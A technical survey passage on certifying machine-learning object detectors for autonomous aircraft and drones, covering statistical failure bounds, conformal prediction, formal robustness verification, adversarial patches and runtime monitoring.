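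*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector for autonomous cargo aircraft. Its final test set has 3,488 real images from only nine flights. If ρ, the correlation between images from the same flight, were 0.1, those images would be equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and a perfect score would give an upper bound of 3.4% on the failure rate. Treating each flight as a single test would give a bound of 28%. The developers don't split images from the same landing between the training and test sets. This prevents an inflated score but doesn't add to the evidence from the nine flights.

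### Changing the mix of conditions

A failure rate, like the search drone's average recall, depends on the mix of conditions. If a detector fails in 1% of encounters in clear air and 10% in fog, its overall failure rate is 1.45% for an operator with 5% of encounters in fog and 3.7% for one with 30%.

Importance weighting converts a result from the tested mix to the operator's mix. It multiplies each trial by

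w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

where p_use(x) is how often condition x occurs in service and p_test(x) is how often it occurs in the test. Suppose a team runs 500 encounters in clear air, with 5 failures, and 500 in fog, with 50 failures. The raw rate is 5.5%. For an operator with 5% fog, each clear encounter gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each foggy one 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The weighted rate is

(5 × 1.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 1.45%

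Large weights make the estimate unreliable. If only 10 of 1,000 test encounters are in fog and the operator expects 30% fog, each foggy encounter gets a weight of 30. One more failure in fog then raises the estimated failure rate by three percentage points. The effective sample size for weighted trials is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each trial. Here it is about 105, so the 1,000 weighted encounters give roughly the precision of 105 unweighted ones.

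If the test includes no foggy encounters, p_test is zero for fog and the weight is undefined. The failure rate in fog could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the operator's overall rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%. The clear-air data can't narrow that range without an assumption about how the detector behaves in fog.

Weighting is also valid only if foggy encounters in service are as difficult as those in the test. If the team tested in light haze and the operator flies in dense fog, the failure rate measured for "fog" doesn't apply. The calculation also leaves out any condition that nobody listed, such as snow on the ground.

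### Estimating P_fail for a runway detector

Showing directly that a detector fails no more than once in 10,000 landing approaches would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Durand and colleagues propose a way to estimate the failure probability, P_fail, with far fewer simulated runs. First, a hazard analysis of the whole aircraft sets the highest failure probability allowed for the detector, which is 10⁻⁴ per approach in their example. The developers then describe the conditions of an approach as probability distributions. To keep the example simple, Durand and colleagues vary only the angle of descent, centred on 3 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0 to 4 nautical miles.

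A simulator turns each pair of values into an image, and the run counts as a failure if the detector misses the runway. Most randomly sampled images would be easy, so the developers use an algorithm from Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from the runs so far where the detector will fail. In each round, the algorithm tests three new points: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region.

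After the last round, the algorithm applies the fitted model to a grid of 250,000 combinations of angle and distance:

P_fail ≈ Σ p(xᵢ)g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is how likely the combination is in service, and g(xᵢ) is 1 if the model predicts a failure and 0 if it doesn't. In Moss and colleagues' test, the runway detector failed in 571 of 999 runs, but P_fail was only 5.8 × 10⁻³, because the algorithm was designed to search for failures. Random sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of runs.

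The method needs fewer runs than the 3/n rule because its Gaussian process assumes that similar conditions are likely to give similar results, which makes each run evidence about nearby conditions too. On three invented problems with known failure probabilities, the estimates were within 1% of the truth after 999 runs. But the method could miss a small patch of failures between the tested points, and the runway result is a single estimate without a confidence interval.

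The result also depends on the assumed distributions, as Moss and colleagues acknowledge. Durand and colleagues report the same P_fail, 5.8 × 10⁻³, using different distributions and 33 rounds instead of 333. Their distributions put about 18% of images more than 2 nautical miles from the runway, compared with about 5% for Moss and colleagues. Such exact agreement between the two calculations would be surprising, so the figure is best read as an illustration.

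Three further assumptions matter for anyone who wants to copy the method:

- The simulated images have to resemble real ones closely enough that the detector fails in the same places. Durand and colleagues recommend checking some of the simulated points in flight.
- The chosen parameters have to include whatever causes failures. Angle and distance say nothing about fog or a dirty lens, and a grid becomes impractical as parameters are added. With ten parameters at only ten values each, it would have ten billion points.
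- The trial has to match the requirement. The limit is per approach, but each simulated trial is a single image. A 0.58% miss rate per image could mean brief, harmless gaps in many approaches or a runway that stays undetected throughout a few.

In the worked example, the estimate is 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues stopped the algorithm early to show what a developer could do next. The developer could improve the detector in the conditions where it fails, without training on the test images, or use it only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where the researchers say it could meet the limit. Software can enforce the distance restriction, but the aircraft then needs other guidance until it gets that close.

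### How the rest of the aircraft lowers the burden

Durand and colleagues' illustrative hazard table limits incorrect latitudes to one in ten million approaches and missed runways to fewer than one in 10,000. The detector's limit can be looser because it doesn't steer the aircraft alone. A tracker follows the runway's corners between frames, and a health monitor rejects results that have low confidence, an impossible shape or a sudden jump in position. The aircraft also compares the camera's position estimate with satellite navigation and a radio landing aid.

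A monitor can reject a false runway, but it can't supply a runway the detector missed. A second source of position helps with both errors, provided it keeps working when the camera fails.

If the detector fails once in 10,000 approaches and the backup independently fails once in 1,000, both fail together once in ten million. If 1% of the detector's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as a power fault, the joint rate rises to about one in 900,000, eleven times as high. The shared causes then add far more to the joint rate than the backup's independent failures do. A developer who claims a looser limit for the detector therefore has to test whether the two systems fail together, as well as how often each fails.

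### Conformal prediction: a margin around the box

Conformal prediction enlarges a trained detector's boxes by a margin chosen so that a stated share of them (the coverage) contain the whole object. The method makes no assumption about how the detector works, but it needs a calibration set of labelled images that the detector hasn't trained on.

For one side of the box, say the top, the steps are as follows:

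1. Run the detector on the calibration images and match its boxes to the true ones.
2. For each match, record how many pixels the true top edge lies above the predicted one. This is the score, and it is negative if the predicted box already extends far enough.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the desired coverage. With 99 scores and 90% coverage, this is the 90th.
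4. Move the top edge of every new box up by that many pixels.

If the 90th-lowest of the 99 calibration scores is 6 pixels, every new box gets 6 more pixels at the top. The guarantee holds because, if a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the margin is large enough.

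To guarantee 90% coverage for a whole box, the usual method allows each of the four sides a quarter of the 10% error, or 2.5%, which means using the 98th of 99 scores. The result is cautious because errors on different sides often occur together. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) allowed each side a 10% error on road images, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box. The measured coverage was 69–75%.

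Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied the method to images from landing aircraft. After detection, other software crops the image to the detector's box and looks for the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off a corner can spoil the position estimate. Two YOLO detectors had mAPs of 96.9 and 98.1 on the test images, but their scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3 when a detection counted only if the box contained the entire runway. Adding margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels per side to the boxes raised these scores to between 53 and 57.

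The target in that study was 70% coverage, and the measured coverage was 73.9–77.1%. A 99% target would need larger margins. The runways were also large in the image, and the enlarged boxes averaged nearly 200 pixels across. Adding the same 7-pixel margin to each side of a 10-pixel box around a person would make it 24 pixels across, which is good enough for a search but not for avoiding a person at close range.

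### What coverage leaves out

Coverage is an average over all images. If 5% of images are foggy, a method can cover 94% of objects in clear air and only 14% in fog and still reach 90% overall. Calibrating each condition or class separately solves this, but each group then needs its own data. For 90% coverage of whole boxes, each group needs at least 39 scores, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores. A rare class, such as trucks, may not have that many.

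Margins also don't help with objects the detector misses. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), margins raised the share of detected signals that lay entirely inside their boxes from 10.6% to about 90%. Those percentages exclude signals the detector missed. If a detector finds 70% of people and its boxes fully contain 90% of those, only 63% of all people are fully inside a box.

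A related method, conformal risk control, can limit misses by calibrating the confidence threshold instead of the margin. It chooses the highest threshold τ for which

(n/(n + 1)) R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in n calibration images and α is the largest acceptable share. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the average miss rate in calibration has to be 19.2% or lower.

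In a preliminary study, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) applied this method to a YOLOv8 detector on road images. The threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night, well above the 20% limit. Calibrating on night images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a search team to use. The study also found that the detector returned no box at any usable threshold for 11–18% of objects, so no calibration could meet a limit of 5%.

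### Why shift breaks the guarantee, and what can replace it

The rank argument requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A foggy image after 99 clear ones isn't exchangeable with them. Its error will probably be among the largest, so the chance that its error ranks among the 90 smallest of the 100 errors is less than 90%.

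*Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) found that even the lowest level of synthetic corruption often pushed image classifiers below their 90% coverage target. Motion blur did the most harm on average and changes in brightness the least. Recalibrating on fresh data can restore coverage, as it did in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) with 1,000 images from the new source. A drone operator would have to collect and label images from the new conditions before relying on the coverage guarantee.

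Ries and colleagues also report 69–72% coverage for a detector trained on one road dataset and tested on another, CODA. But they appear to have calibrated the margins on part of CODA itself, so the result doesn't show that margins calibrated on the first dataset would have worked on CODA.

Several variants of conformal prediction try to preserve coverage without new labels for every change. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a weighted version for a system calibrated on morning images and used in the afternoon. It gives more weight to the scores of morning images that resemble afternoon ones. This is importance weighting again, so it fails in the same way if no morning images resemble the afternoon ones.

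Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the permitted error after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

In *When World Models Lie* (2026), errₜ is 1 if the last prediction set missed the true value and 0 if it contained it. With a target α of 0.1 and a step size λ of 0.05, one miss cuts αₜ from 0.1 to 0.055, which widens the next margin. The method doesn't require exchangeable data, but it does need the true value after each step. A landing drone might get that value a few seconds late, when the pad is close and easy to locate, but a search drone that flies past a missing person doesn't get it at all.

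*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses cases where known conditions occur in new, unknown proportions. In tests on image classifiers with 26 groups of images, its three methods met the coverage target under every mix of groups, while standard conformal prediction fell short under some. A simpler method, calibrated for the worst group, far exceeded the target. For a drone, the three methods could handle a season with more fog than usual, provided the calibration images include fog.

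## What can be proved about a detector's robustness?

A test result describes only the images in the test. A statistical bound such as the 3/n rule extends that result to new images from the same source, with a stated chance of being wrong. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. For example, a proof might show that a detector finds the runway in one image under every brightness change of up to 1%.

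The usual property concerns one image x with a true box B. It covers every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε:

IoU(box(x′), B) ≥ 0.5 for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

Each image needs its own proof, even the next frame of the same video. A developer who has proofs for 35 of 36 images still needs statistics to estimate how often a proof would succeed on new images. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the 95% confidence bound would allow the proof to fail on up to one new image in eight.

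There are too many changed images to check one at a time. If each pixel of a 32-by-32 greyscale image could only stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there would be 3¹⁰²⁴ images, a number with 489 digits. Verification programs therefore calculate with ranges of values at once.

### Why detection is harder to verify than classification

A classifier returns one score per class, and the verifier only has to show that the correct class keeps the highest score. A detector such as YOLOv3 returns far more, with 10,647 candidate boxes for each image, according to *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacks that target the step where duplicate boxes are removed. Software then discards low-confidence boxes and deletes duplicates.

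Both of these steps can change the output abruptly. Suppose two overlapping boxes have confidences of 0.81 and 0.80. A tiny change in the image can reverse their order, and the software then keeps the other box, which may fit the object worse. A verifier has to allow for every order the scores could take.

The IoU calculation is also hard to verify, because IoU is a ratio of areas and most verification tools handle only linear properties. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, solved this part of the problem for a network that returns a single box. They left duplicate removal and the YOLO detectors to future work.

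### Interval bounds on two neurons

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in a network with a range and carries the ranges from layer to layer. Take an invented network in which one pixel, x, feeds two neurons:

a = max(0, 2x) and b = max(0, x + 0.2)

The confidence score is a − b, and the detector reports an object if the score is at least 0.1. With x = 0.5, the score is 0.3. The table shows what happens when the pixel can vary by 0.05 and by 0.1.

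| Pixel | a | b | Score, by intervals | Score, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45–0.55 | 0.90–1.10 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.15–0.45 | 0.25–0.35 |
| 0.40–0.60 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.00–0.60 | 0.20–0.40 |

The interval method calculates the lowest score as the smallest a minus the largest b. For the smaller change this is 0.15, which proves that the detector still reports the object. For the larger change it is 0, so the proof fails, although the real score never drops below 0.2. This happens because the method combines the value of a at x = 0.4 with the value of b at x = 0.6, and the pixel can't be both 0.4 and 0.6 at once. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the detector is unsafe.

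*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, points out that these errors accumulate with each layer. A tighter method, CROWN, bounds each neuron with straight lines that depend on the input. It keeps track of the pixel that a and b share, and would find the exact range in this example.

### From intervals to IoU

For a detector, this calculation gives a range for each edge of the box. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels square, the detector returns it exactly, and verification shows that each edge can move by at most 3 pixels. A simple method bounds the overlap and the union in the IoU formula separately. The overlap could be as small as 34 × 34 = 1,156 pixels and the union as large as 2,560, so the method guarantees an IoU of only 0.45, which is too low to prove the detector robust.

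No single box has both of those values. Cohen and colleagues showed that IoU always falls as an edge moves away from its true position, so the worst box must have every edge at one end of its range. That leaves 16 boxes to check. The worst of them here has all four edges moved inwards, with an IoU of 1,156/1,600, or 0.72, so the proof succeeds.

Small objects allow less error in the predicted box. For a true box 10 pixels square, the verifier would have to show that no edge moves by more than about 1.5 pixels.

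### How large a network, and how large a change?

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on synthetic 256-by-256-pixel images of runways at Reykjavík's domestic airport, seen in clear weather from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. The network had three convolutional and three fully connected layers. Its published layer sizes imply roughly 900,000 neurons. The table gives the share of boxes for which the method proved that IoU stays at 0.5 or above, using CROWN for the network itself.

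| Change | Size | Simple IoU bound | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

(The paper gives the number of images as 40, but the percentages for noise and brightness fit 36 images and those for contrast fit 97.)

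If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, which is less than the camera's rounding error. The brightness changes are more realistic but still small, at one to two steps. Proofs for noise are harder because every pixel can change independently, while a single value determines how a brightness change affects all the pixels.

With a brightness change of 0.002, the network's boxes were unstable when the aircraft was far from the runway, and in one image the lower bound on IoU was only 0.34. This is a bad sign for drones, whose targets are often smaller than a distant runway.

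The detector is also only the first stage of a landing system. A second network finds the runway's corners, and Cohen and colleagues compared their detector results with Kouvaros and colleagues' earlier verification of one such network. All of the detector's boxes were provably stable under noise of 0.0002, but the corner network reached that standard only at 0.00000001, so the whole system would be guaranteed only against noise 20,000 times smaller than the detector alone. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which introduces a larger set of runway images, adds that vision-based landing studies typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator, which makes their results hard for others to check.

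An exact verifier avoids the false failures of interval methods but needs far more time. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified an Airbus prototype classifier with about 8,000 neurons. It sorts 32-by-32 greyscale images taken from a taxiing aircraft, already centred on the object, into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty background. They allowed 6.25 hours for each query and 80 hours for each image, and the noise and brightness analysis still ran out of time on 48 of 1,145 images.

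A network proved safe against one level of noise is also safe against any lower level, so 59% of the noise and brightness queries were settled without running the verifier. The classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. Airbus doesn't plan to use this version in its products.

Proofs also become scarcer as the required accuracy rises. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) tried to prove that a network locates key points on an object accurately even when part of the image is hidden. With the loosest limit on position error, the proof succeeded for 199 of 200 images. With the tightest, it succeeded for only 10 of 97, although 86 of the 97 passed ordinary tests. Some of the 76 images that passed the tests but were not proved may have a failure that the tests missed, and others may be safe even though the method cannot prove it.

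### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a different approach that works with any detector, including the step that removes duplicate boxes. The method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each copy and takes the median of each box coordinate. The guarantee applies to the resulting "smoothed" detector, not the original.

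The guarantee rests on how much two clouds of noise overlap. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance ε, the noisy copies shift by the same distance. When ε is small compared with the noise's standard deviation σ, most of the shifted copies could equally have come from the original image. The median coordinate of the shifted image must then lie between two percentiles of the original's coordinates:

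Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) + ε/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. For ε/σ = 0.5, the bounds on the median are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If 31% of the noisy copies put the left edge of a car below pixel 100 and 69% put it below pixel 104, no change to the image within ε can move the median position of that edge outside the range from 100 to 104. The percentiles are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the certificate combines a proof with a statistical estimate. Chiang and colleagues set the confidence of each estimate at 99.999%.

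Their experiments used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so the percentiles were about the 7th and the 93rd. Boxes also had to be lined up before medians could be taken, because noise changes their number and order. The best method grouped them by class and by position on a 3-by-3 grid, then sorted each group by location. Smoothing lowered YOLOv3's average precision on COCO from 48.7 to 32.0, even without an attack. The certified average precision, a lower limit that holds against every attack within ε, was 4.2.

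An attack on the smoothed detector reduced recall by only 1.1%, so the certificate may greatly understate its robustness. Without a program that removed most of the added noise before detection, the ordinary score would have been 9.5 and the certified score 0.4.

In this method, ε limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. An attacker who alters only a person covering 10 by 10 pixels can change each pixel's three colour values by about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a whole colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, the same ε allows about an eighth of a step per value.

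Each image also needed 2,000 passes through the detector. That would take about 46 seconds at 43.7 frames a second, the speed Ye and Kyrkou measured for the smallest YOLOv11 model on a drone's computer. Chiang and colleagues wrote that the certified scores were far below what real applications need. Later work extended smoothing to camera motion, but Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that the method needs a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene.

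### Deliberate attacks and patches

Weather changes an image in ways that don't depend on the detector, while an attacker looks for the change that harms the detector most. A proof of robustness covers both kinds of change. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack might succeed.

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) looked for combinations of camera roll and contrast that would make a runway-landing system misjudge its position. A standard attack, which follows the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest), did no better than random sampling when only roll varied, and worse when contrast varied too. With roll of up to 10 degrees and moderate changes in contrast, the median error it found levelled off at about 500 metres. A search over the whole range found a median error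 above 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

Physical attacks don't need access to the camera or its software. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes how an attacker can put a pattern on the object using stickers, posters or clothes. Chiang and colleagues list earlier experiments in which printed patches deceived person detectors and patterned clothing hid its wearer from several detection systems. Some digital attacks work even when the patch doesn't touch the object, and other attacks create false boxes.

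Those examples concern ordinary photographs and views from the ground, whereas a drone's height makes a patch smaller in the image. With a focal length of 2000 pixels, a patch one metre wide on a car roof covers 67 pixels from 30 metres and 20 pixels from 100 metres. If software shrinks the frame from 3840 to 640 pixels wide, those widths become 11 and 3 pixels, and 3 pixels are too few to preserve a detailed pattern. Dim light adds noise to the pattern, and haze lowers its contrast. But the car loses detail too, so a blurred patch may still hide a car that the detector could barely find without it.

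A patch is also present in every frame, so one that fools the detector at a given height and angle can cause runs of misses too long for a tracker to bridge.

A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so a limit on the total pixel change doesn't describe it well. A patch certificate instead covers any pattern at any position, up to a given patch size. Chiang and colleagues suggest building one for detectors from a method designed for image classifiers. In that method, the classifier labels many narrow bands of the image separately, and each label counts as one vote. Suppose the image is 640 pixels wide, the bands are 20 pixels wide and the patch is 30. The patch can touch at most 49 of the 640 possible bands. Each of those 49 votes can at most move from the leading class to the next, which reduces the lead by two, so the patch can't change the result if the lead is more than 98 votes.

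Such a certificate doesn't cover a larger patch, and it covers several patches only if the calculation allows for them. It also can't protect a very small object. If the patch covers all 10 pixels of a person's width, no information about the person remains in the image.

### Can a proof cover fog or a new camera angle?

In the fog example earlier, the brightness of the road rose from 0.30 to 0.73. A proof for arbitrary pixel changes would therefore need ε = 0.43, more than 500 times the largest noise level in the table above. Such a proof is impossible, because the car had a brightness of 0.60, so changes of only 0.15 can make the car and the road the same grey, and no detector can find a car in a uniform image. A faster verifier would not help, because the set of images to be verified would still include ones in which the car can't be seen.

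The remedy is to describe the condition by its own parameters. Elboher and colleagues define a contrast change as

x = μ + c(x′ − μ)

where x′ is the original pixel, μ is a fixed brightness and c is the contrast factor. If μ is the brightness of the fog and c is the share of light that gets through, this is exactly the fog equation for a scene at a constant distance. A camera pointing straight down at flat ground comes close to that. Elboher and colleagues set μ to 0.2585, which is much darker than fog, but the same calculation with a higher μ would cover idealised fog.

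The proof would still not cover patchy fog or sensor noise. Elboher and colleagues found no immediate way to combine noise with contrast in one query.

Camera movement is harder, because it moves objects across the image. At a focal length of 2000 pixels, a rotation of one degree shifts the picture by about 35 pixels, which can change a pixel at the edge of a white line from white to black. Durand and colleagues calculate how each pixel's value varies with the camera's position and angle. They find straight lines that provably stay above and below that curve, and pass the lines to a verifier.

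When the camera changes position, the method assumes a flat scene in which nothing hides anything else. That assumption fits a runway or a painted landing pad better than a woodland. If the camera only rotates, the scene doesn't need to be flat, so the method could also apply to a gimbal that shakes above trees.

Durand and colleagues tested a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible, which is a simpler task than finding it. They could certify only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. For networks that recognise road signs, they certified no images for rotations of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to a metre, although 178 of those queries ran out of time. The runway classifier may still be right on the other 99% of images when the camera turns by a degree, because failing to certify an image does not prove an error. The classifier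 was not trained for robustness, and such training might raise the certified share.

The search that Theau and Ducoffe used can handle a larger system, in which a YOLOv8 detector finds the runway's corners and a solver turns them into a position. The study defined failure as a position error above 1,000 metres, a very loose limit for landing, and counted a missed runway as an error of 5,000 metres. At distances below about 2,600 metres, the search made the system fail in more than 90% of images when it was allowed a roll of around 15 degrees. At longer distances, it needed about 30 degrees.

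Theau and Ducoffe report that the search narrowed the region that could contain the worst case by over 80% within ten steps. The search is certain to find the worst case only if it continues indefinitely and the detector keeps choosing the same box as the image turns. A search stopped after ten or thirty steps gives good evidence about where failures lie and may find a concrete one. It does not prove that the remaining angles are safe, although Theau and Ducoffe describe the angles at which no attack succeeded as a zone of guaranteed robustness.

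Nobody has a formula with a few parameters that generates all the roofs, trees and vehicles in a new city, so a verifier can start only from existing images. The proofs by Cohen and colleagues cover small changes to images of one airport in clear weather. A runway elsewhere would need new images and new proofs.

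## Can a drone tell in flight that its detector is unreliable?

Tests and proofs done before take-off don't cover every scene a drone will film, so engineers add a runtime monitor, which checks during flight whether the detector's output is reliable. Monitors can recognise many bad conditions, such as darkness or a failing camera, but they are much worse at recognising that the detector has missed a particular object. Most of their alarms can also be false even when their error rates look low.

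### Why the confidence score isn't enough

The simplest monitor is the detector's own confidence score. It works if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. The Air Force target recogniser described earlier was badly calibrated on its second sensor, where its confidence stayed high although most of its answers were wrong.

A score can stay high on unfamiliar objects because of how the detector calculates it. Many detectors multiply each feature by a learned weight, add up the results and turn the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

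s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose straight edges and a rectangular outline count towards "car", and an ordinary car totals 2, which gives a score of 0.88. A skip with longer, sharper edges might total 4 and score 0.98. Training corrects wrong scores on the training images, but nothing in the formula lowers the score of an object unlike any of them. Other detectors use softmax, which makes the scores of all classes add up to 1, even when the object belongs to none of them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), points out that softmax only normalises scores and often produces overconfident ones.

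Developers can correct the scores using held-out images, for example by dividing every z by the same constant. Dividing by 2 would lower the skip's score to 0.88. But a constant fitted mostly to clear images can be wrong in fog, and good average calibration can hide this, as good average coverage can for conformal margins. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives an example of predictions that are calibrated on average but not within subgroups, and proposes testing each subgroup separately.

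### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, i.e. images unlike the training data. But these aren't always the images a detector gets wrong. It can miss a person in an ordinary daylight image of a city it trained on, and it can draw an accurate box around a red car in a snowy field even if its training data had no snow. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor's task is to catch errors, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for that.

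The experiments tested the substitute on image classifiers and small everyday photographs, not drone images. They also simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, in 54 combinations of dataset and network. When all the unfamiliar images showed classes absent from training, this detector still typically let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It let through more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

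OOD detection can also reject correct answers. In one example, extra brightness lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. The study also tested six real monitors, and their ranking depended on whether they had to detect unfamiliar images or errors. A developer who chooses a monitor by its OOD results may therefore not get the one that catches the most errors.

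### Checking the flight against the ODD

An altimeter and a clock can show that a drone has left its ODD, and the camera's exposure settings can show that the light is too dim. These checks need no learned model, so they are easy to test. Visibility is harder to measure because small drones rarely carry an instrument for it. Software can measure image contrast instead, but a smooth snowfield has low contrast even in clear air. According to Ferreira and colleagues, simple image statistics are good at detecting sensor faults and changes in light or weather, but not new kinds of object.

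A separate limit for each parameter may be too simple, because the safe altitude can depend on visibility. A search drone might work at 100 metres in clear air but only at 40 metres in fog. The data-derived ODD score of Christensen and colleagues can capture such dependencies because it measures how close the current combination of conditions is to recorded ones. Developers can also supply conditions known to lie outside the ODD. The method then narrows the bell-shaped functions around the recorded points until all the outside conditions score below a set limit.

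An ODD monitor can warn that it is too dark or that the drone is too high before the detector makes an error, but it can't warn of errors that happen within the ODD's limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines ODD checks with OOD detection and checks on the model's own behaviour, and applies them to a detector that finds runways during landing.

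### Scores from the detector's features

An OOD score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. One common version, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the list of features the detector computes for the new image. If the features are independent, d² is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations. An image that is 2 standard deviations from the mean on one feature and 3 on another has a d² of 4 + 9 = 13. With two normally distributed features, 95% of familiar images have a d² below 6, so a monitor with a limit of 6 would reject this image, along with 5% of familiar images.

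Another method is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike those the autoencoder was trained on. Ferreira and colleagues warn that an autoencoder may not learn the same features as the detector it monitors, so the images it reconstructs poorly may not be the ones on which the detector fails.

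These scores can respond to fog, noise or a new landscape without a separate rule for each. However, one strangely dressed person 10 pixels wide will hardly change a score for the whole frame. Dario and colleagues note that researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers and very few for object detectors. Valentin adds that simple methods often give overlapping scores to familiar and unfamiliar images, so no threshold separates them cleanly.

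It is also unclear whether a monitor should treat a new combination of familiar conditions as unfamiliar. A detector may have trained on snow by day and bare ground at dusk, but never on snow at dusk. If it works on snow at dusk anyway, a monitor that rejects those images grounds the drone needlessly.

A learned monitor also needs testing. Christensen and colleagues left neural out-of-distribution detectors out of their comparison partly because such a detector would itself need an operational design domain.

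### Running more than one model

Developers can train several detectors, called an ensemble, and compare their outputs. If five detectors give a possible person scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the mean is 0.5, the same as if all five had given 0.5, but the spread shows their disagreement. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it uses a single network, which is run several times with different neurons switched off at random.

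The detectors are most likely to disagree when the training data don't determine the answer, as with a half-hidden person. But detectors trained on the same images have the same gaps, so all five may confidently label a skip as a car.

Repeated runs may take too long for a drone in flight. Ye and Kyrkou measured the speed of the medium YOLOv11 on a drone's computer at 10 watts. At that speed, ten runs would take almost 0.9 seconds, during which a drone at 30 km/h flies 7 metres. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the available approximations are either too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

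### Consistency across time and sensors

Real objects move smoothly and have plausible sizes. A car 4.5 metres long, seen from 100 metres by a camera with a focal length of 2000 pixels, appears 90 pixels long, so a "car" 20 pixels long is suspect. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that flag boxes which flicker between frames, and others that learn the usual size of boxes in each part of the image. Lidar or a second camera allows further checks.

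Consistency checks are good at finding brief errors but miss steady ones, such as a rock that the detector labels as a person in every frame. Comparing two similar cameras can also fail, because fog can hide the same object in the sky from both.

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) introduces Superialist, which looks for inconsistent flying instead of inconsistent boxes. It uses an autoencoder to learn a drone's normal control signals and flags unusual ones. The study's dataset has about 5,000 simulated flights. On average, the first flag came when the drone was about 3.6 metres from an obstacle, 46 seconds before it was within a metre.

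The drone therefore got only 2.6 metres closer in 46 seconds, so it probably spent much of that time hesitating or flying alongside the obstacle. At 10 metres per second, a drone heading straight for a cable covers 3.6 metres in about a third of a second. A drone that hasn't detected a cable also has nothing to make it hesitate, so its control signals may look normal until it hits the cable.

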